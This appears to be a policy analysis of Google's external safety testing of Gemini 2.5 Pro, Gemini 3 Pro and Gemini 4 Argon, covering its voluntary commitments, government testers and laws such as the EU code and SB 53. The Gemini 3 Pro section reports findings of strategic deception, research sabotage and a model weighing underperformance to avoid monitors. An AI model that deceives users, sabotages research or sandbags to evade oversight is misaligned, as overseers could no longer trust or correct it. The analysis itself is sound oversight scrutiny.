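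The only timing Google has confirmed for outside testing is that UK AISI received the model after release. The letter's defender inferred that no other outsider had received it earlier, calling this a "fairly safe bet", and the technical report gives the inference considerable support. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's external testing programme focused on the version dated 6 May, six weeks after the public release. The testers worked for "a number of weeks" through AI Studio, Google's website for developers. They could question the model and read its answers, and could turn the safety filters down or off, as AI Studio's other users could. In April, Google's spokesperson had also mentioned only internal tests, although evidence of outside testing would have helped the company.

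This evidence is not conclusive. Google had already referred to external testers on 28 April, eight days before the date of the version they are known to have tested. Some testers may have used an earlier version, or Google may have been describing its usual practice. Google has not said when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis received the model. Most likely, no outsider tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe risks before the public could use it, but only Google and the testers could confirm this.

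Even if that is right, it is hard to call it a breach of paragraph I. Google could say that it did not consider outside tests appropriate for an early version, and nobody has the authority to overrule it. Paragraph I also did not clearly entitle UK AISI to access the model, because Google's home government is American, as Nolan and Kahn also concluded. Google has not publicly answered their question about whether an American government body tested the model.

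The parliamentarians have a stronger argument based on the preamble, which promises external red-teaming without qualification. But outside testing that starts after release still counts as external red-teaming, so Google probably kept this promise too, though only minimally. It had done more for the first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), outside groups had several weeks of access to a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra, which Google did not offer to the public until February 2024.

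The delay also had practical consequences. Google ran multiple-choice tests on chemistry but no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks, and noted that its external testers covered chemistry. If those testers began only after release, nobody had done such an assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release. The external testers also examined whether the model could help people radicalise others or damage democracy, for which Google had no closely matching tests.

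### Did Google explain who tested it?

In paragraph VIII, Google promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. PauseAI says Google "explicitly" violated this paragraph by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. The background document PauseAI released with its letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, makes the same charge.

Google has a reasonable defence to the complaint that it did not name Apollo Research and the other outside testers. It can reply that paragraph VIII requires an explanation of how outsiders take part, not a list of names, and that a general account of its practice is enough. It had outlined its external testing programme in the technical report for Gemini 1.5. In June 2025 it described the testing of 2.5 Pro in some detail, explaining that it paid the testers, that they designed their own methods,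 and that Google's staff then judged how serious the findings were.

It does not work for governments, which are the first example of outsiders in paragraph VIII. In the June report, Google said its testers included civil society and commercial organisations, but did not mention any government body. Nobody could have learned from Google's published documents that UK AISI had tested the model. If UK AISI had not yet received it when Fortune asked in April, Google could have said so, since the words "if at all" call for that answer.

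Google would also struggle to claim that the information was too sensitive. Paragraph VIII, unlike paragraph VII, has no exception for sensitive information, and Google named UK AISI to a magazine in August without any apparent harm. On the most natural reading, Google failed to comply with paragraph VIII for about five months and corrected this only through a statement to the press.

### The government's response

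PauseAI called a protest for 30 June 2025. On 2 July, before the letter appeared, British ministers received a parliamentary question about what assessment they had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied on 7 July, in *Google*, that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She said UK AISI was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers, and she welcomed Google's framework and its "plans to publish safety cases". She did not say whether Google had complied or whether UK AISI had tested the model.

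Ministers had little to enforce. Peter Kyle, technology secretary during the dispute, had said in the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation. Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation".

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter since August 2025. The current edition of its framework partly meets the first of the three requests, because it counts a public preview as a deployment, but it does not meet the other two.

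## How have outsiders tested later Gemini models?

Outsiders tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, in all five risk areas Google assessed, almost certainly before the public could use it. Google published the testers' main findings, but not how long they had or what kind of access they got. For Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship model of autumn 2026, Google published a much longer safety report on the day of general release, about two weeks after a small group of outside users had received the model.

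### What outside testers need

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what UK AISI's staff have found they need to test a model well:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version the public will use;
- the ability to switch safeguards off and on, and to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks);
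- regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, who also share their results;
- enough time to test the model, check the results and report back before release.

The institute also wants to protect its tests, for example through a guarantee that the company will not log them. Otherwise the company could train its next model on the questions.

The institute estimates that quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, its staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. The deepest investigations, which include full expert red teaming and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. The institute describes this sequence as an ideal it is still working towards. It also thinks the science is too young for any outside test to certify that a model is safe.

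Charnock and colleagues offer a scale for comparing the access that different testers get. It combines access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What the tester gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box" access, with a limited view of the model's internals, and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in ability |
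| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently used the same website as the public, after the model's release. Charnock and colleagues class that as no access before deployment, which is below AL1. Even a black-box tester may get more access than an ordinary customer, such as the use of a helpful-only version or a view of the model's written reasoning.

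### Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google based this conclusion on its own tests and on work by "specialist independent groups". It chose the groups for their expertise, and they used their own methods.

| Risk area | What the outsiders tested | What they found |
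|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model helped in expert-run attack scenarios | It could save trained users time, but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four grades; the answers were too incomplete to help much |
| Cyberattack | Realistic hacking tasks | It was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, but struggled more with hard ones |
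| Harmful manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy | Few overtly harmful answers |
| AI research | Whether the model could sabotage research on its successors | It was better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent at complex, multi-step attempts |
| Misalignment | Whether the model would deceive people, or sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it | A "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances |

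The finding on deception is the most troubling. Google's experts accepted that the model might occasionally deceive people who use it as an agent, but they thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its situation. In Google's tests, it passed one of four challenges on stealth and three of 11 on situational awareness.

That reply holds only if Google's tests brought out everything the model could do. Google's staff found transcripts in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one of the stealth challenges, it considered underperforming on its secret task so that the monitors would not stop it, then decided not to. Google looked for cases in which the model had hidden its abilities to avoid seeming dangerous and found none. An independent repeat of the stealth tests would still have been useful,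 but Google does not describe one.

In two of the areas, the outside testers measured something different from what Google's CCLs cover. The CCL for manipulation concerns whether a model can substantially change what people believe and do. Google investigated this in a study with 610 participants, while the outside testers counted harmful answers. The CCLs for AI research concern whether a model can automate or accelerate that research, but the outside testers looked at sabotage. Their work covered risks that Google's tests might have missed, but it could not show whether the model was below those CCLs.

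The outside tests on weapons and hacking came closer to a second opinion, and Google says their results agreed with its own. In Google's hacking tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. Google still judged it to be below the CCL, partly because it failed all 13 challenges in a newer, more realistic set. An outside organisation had helped Google develop both sets. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 access for the kind of large jump seen between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

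Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether AI models helped novices with practical laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, coordinated and partly funded the trial. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, but not Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemini 3*, the commentator Zvi was unsure how valid the results were or what they meant.

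#### Timing, access and names

Google does not say when the outsiders tested Gemini 3 Pro, for how long, or whether they could examine its internals or switch off its safeguards. It says they tested "a similar earlier version" and that their findings informed its judgement on the CCLs. Google relied on that judgement when it approved the launch, so the testers must have reported at least some findings before release, which is a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

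Testing an earlier version of a model gives outsiders more time, and UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing this way. The institute says nobody has settled how to define "similar" versions or how to validate the results. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google itself judged that the final version's abilities had not materially changed and, as a precaution, ran a limited number of extra tests on weapons risks.

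If outside testers had found a serious danger that Google missed, Google might have decided that the model had reached a CCL and needed stronger safeguards, which could have delayed the release. But Google left that decision to its "internal decision making processes", and it does not indicate that testers could block the launch or demand more time. Google published summaries of the findings in its own words, so it is hard for readers to judge how far the testers would agree with phrases like "consistent with internal evaluations".

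The report does not name the testers either. A reader commenting on Zvi's review argued that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on release day and say whether they had seen anything alarming, even if their full reports took longer. This proposal is sensible and would not require anyone to publish dangerous details.

A few weeks later, Isaac and Larter (2025) named some of Google's outside testers in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, writing that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" had tested models including Gemini 3. They do not attribute any particular finding to any of these firms. Google had named the same three firms as testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

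### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. It announced the model on 30 September and said it was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that only a small group of cybersecurity partners received it at first. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026), these partners could use the model without its guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program.

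General release of Gemini 4 Argon followed on 13 October. Two hours after the release announcement, Dragan and Popa (2026) explained Google's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The safety report and the model card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* have the same date. The public had waited 34 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on severe risks.

The partners, however, got the model on 30 September, 13 days before the date on the report. Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, this counted as an external deployment, so Google had to finish its full assessment by then or treat the release as a low-risk exception. Vetting the partners reduced the risk of misuse, but access without guardrails gave them more of the model's hacking ability than an ordinary user would get. Google published the report on 13 October, in time for the general public, but that does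 not show that outside testers had finished before the partners started.

Google DeepMind's Argon report is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has a general section on independent external testing and separate ones for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. Each is about a page long. Another section covers work with "other third parties".

The report's assessments of AI research and loss of control have no separate heading for external testing. Outsiders may still have tested Argon for these risks, but the omission is a noticeable difference from the Gemini 3 Pro report, in which Google summarised outside findings on both sabotage and deception.

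Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Substantial acceleration is one of Google's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and outsiders could not rule it out by testing Argon alone.

### Government testers in Britain and America

In a post on 11 December 2025, Isaac and Larter announced a new memorandum of understanding between Google DeepMind and UK AISI on joint research. Google will share models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two will publish some of their findings together.

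They plan to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They will also study "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms a person's wellbeing, and simulate real-world tasks to help predict AI's effects on the labour market. None of this work is a safety test of a new Gemini model before release.

The testing arrangement is separate from the research partnership and older. Isaac and Larter say Google has worked with UK AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". They do not say whether the institute tested Gemini 3 Pro, and they set no schedule for testing later models. The research partnership may still improve the tests, since UK AISI wants regular technical discussions with developers and is already working with Google on better evaluations.

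Google also signed an agreement with the American government, its home government under the Seoul commitments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's American counterpart, would carry out pre-deployment evaluations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* dates the agreements to 5 May 2026. It adds that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, similar to the first item on UK AISI's list.

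The agreement gave CAISI a way to test Argon almost five months before anyone outside Google received the model, but it is not evidence that CAISI tested it.

METR's result shows that an outsider with enough information can disagree with a company's own account. It does not show that Google is wrong about itself, because the two companies may be progressing differently. The public still has to take much of METR's assessment on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers speed up.

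### What does the law require?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, goes further on outside testing than the Seoul commitments or Google's framework. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most advanced models as part of the risk assessment they complete before putting a model on the European market. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

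The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company that leaves the code still has to meet the Act's requirements in another way.

The code is weakest on the quality of access. It calls for "appropriate" access, information and time, and Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) or something more innovative (AL3). On that reading, Google could satisfy the code with black-box access and minimal information. Companies also send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so Google could comply without telling the public much about its testers.

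California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models, which almost certainly includes Google. They must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to use outside evaluators, name them or say when the evaluators did their work. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

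If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google could hardly have released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and left the safety report until April. The law may also apply to Argon's limited release. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The cybersecurity partners seem to have received Argon for use, which suggests that Google had to publish its summaries by 30 September. It may have done so, because Google's list says the model card was "updated" on 13 October, and an earlier version could have existed.

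### Has Google done what the parliamentarians asked?

The August 2025 letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google has largely done this in the current edition of its framework.

The parliamentarians also wanted a specific timeline for safety reports on all future models, which Google's framework still lacks. Google has improved in practice, publishing the Gemini 3 Pro report in the month of release and the Argon report on the day of general release. SB 53 now sets a deadline for the summaries it requires, but Google has not promised one for its full reports.

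Google has made the least progress on the request to state, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders are testing the model, and exactly when. For Gemini 3 Pro, it named three firms several weeks after release, gave no dates and did not say whether a government body had tested that model. The public can learn from Google's agreements with UK AISI and CAISI who may test Gemini models in general, but not which agency tested Argon or whether it finished before Google gave the model to its first outside users.
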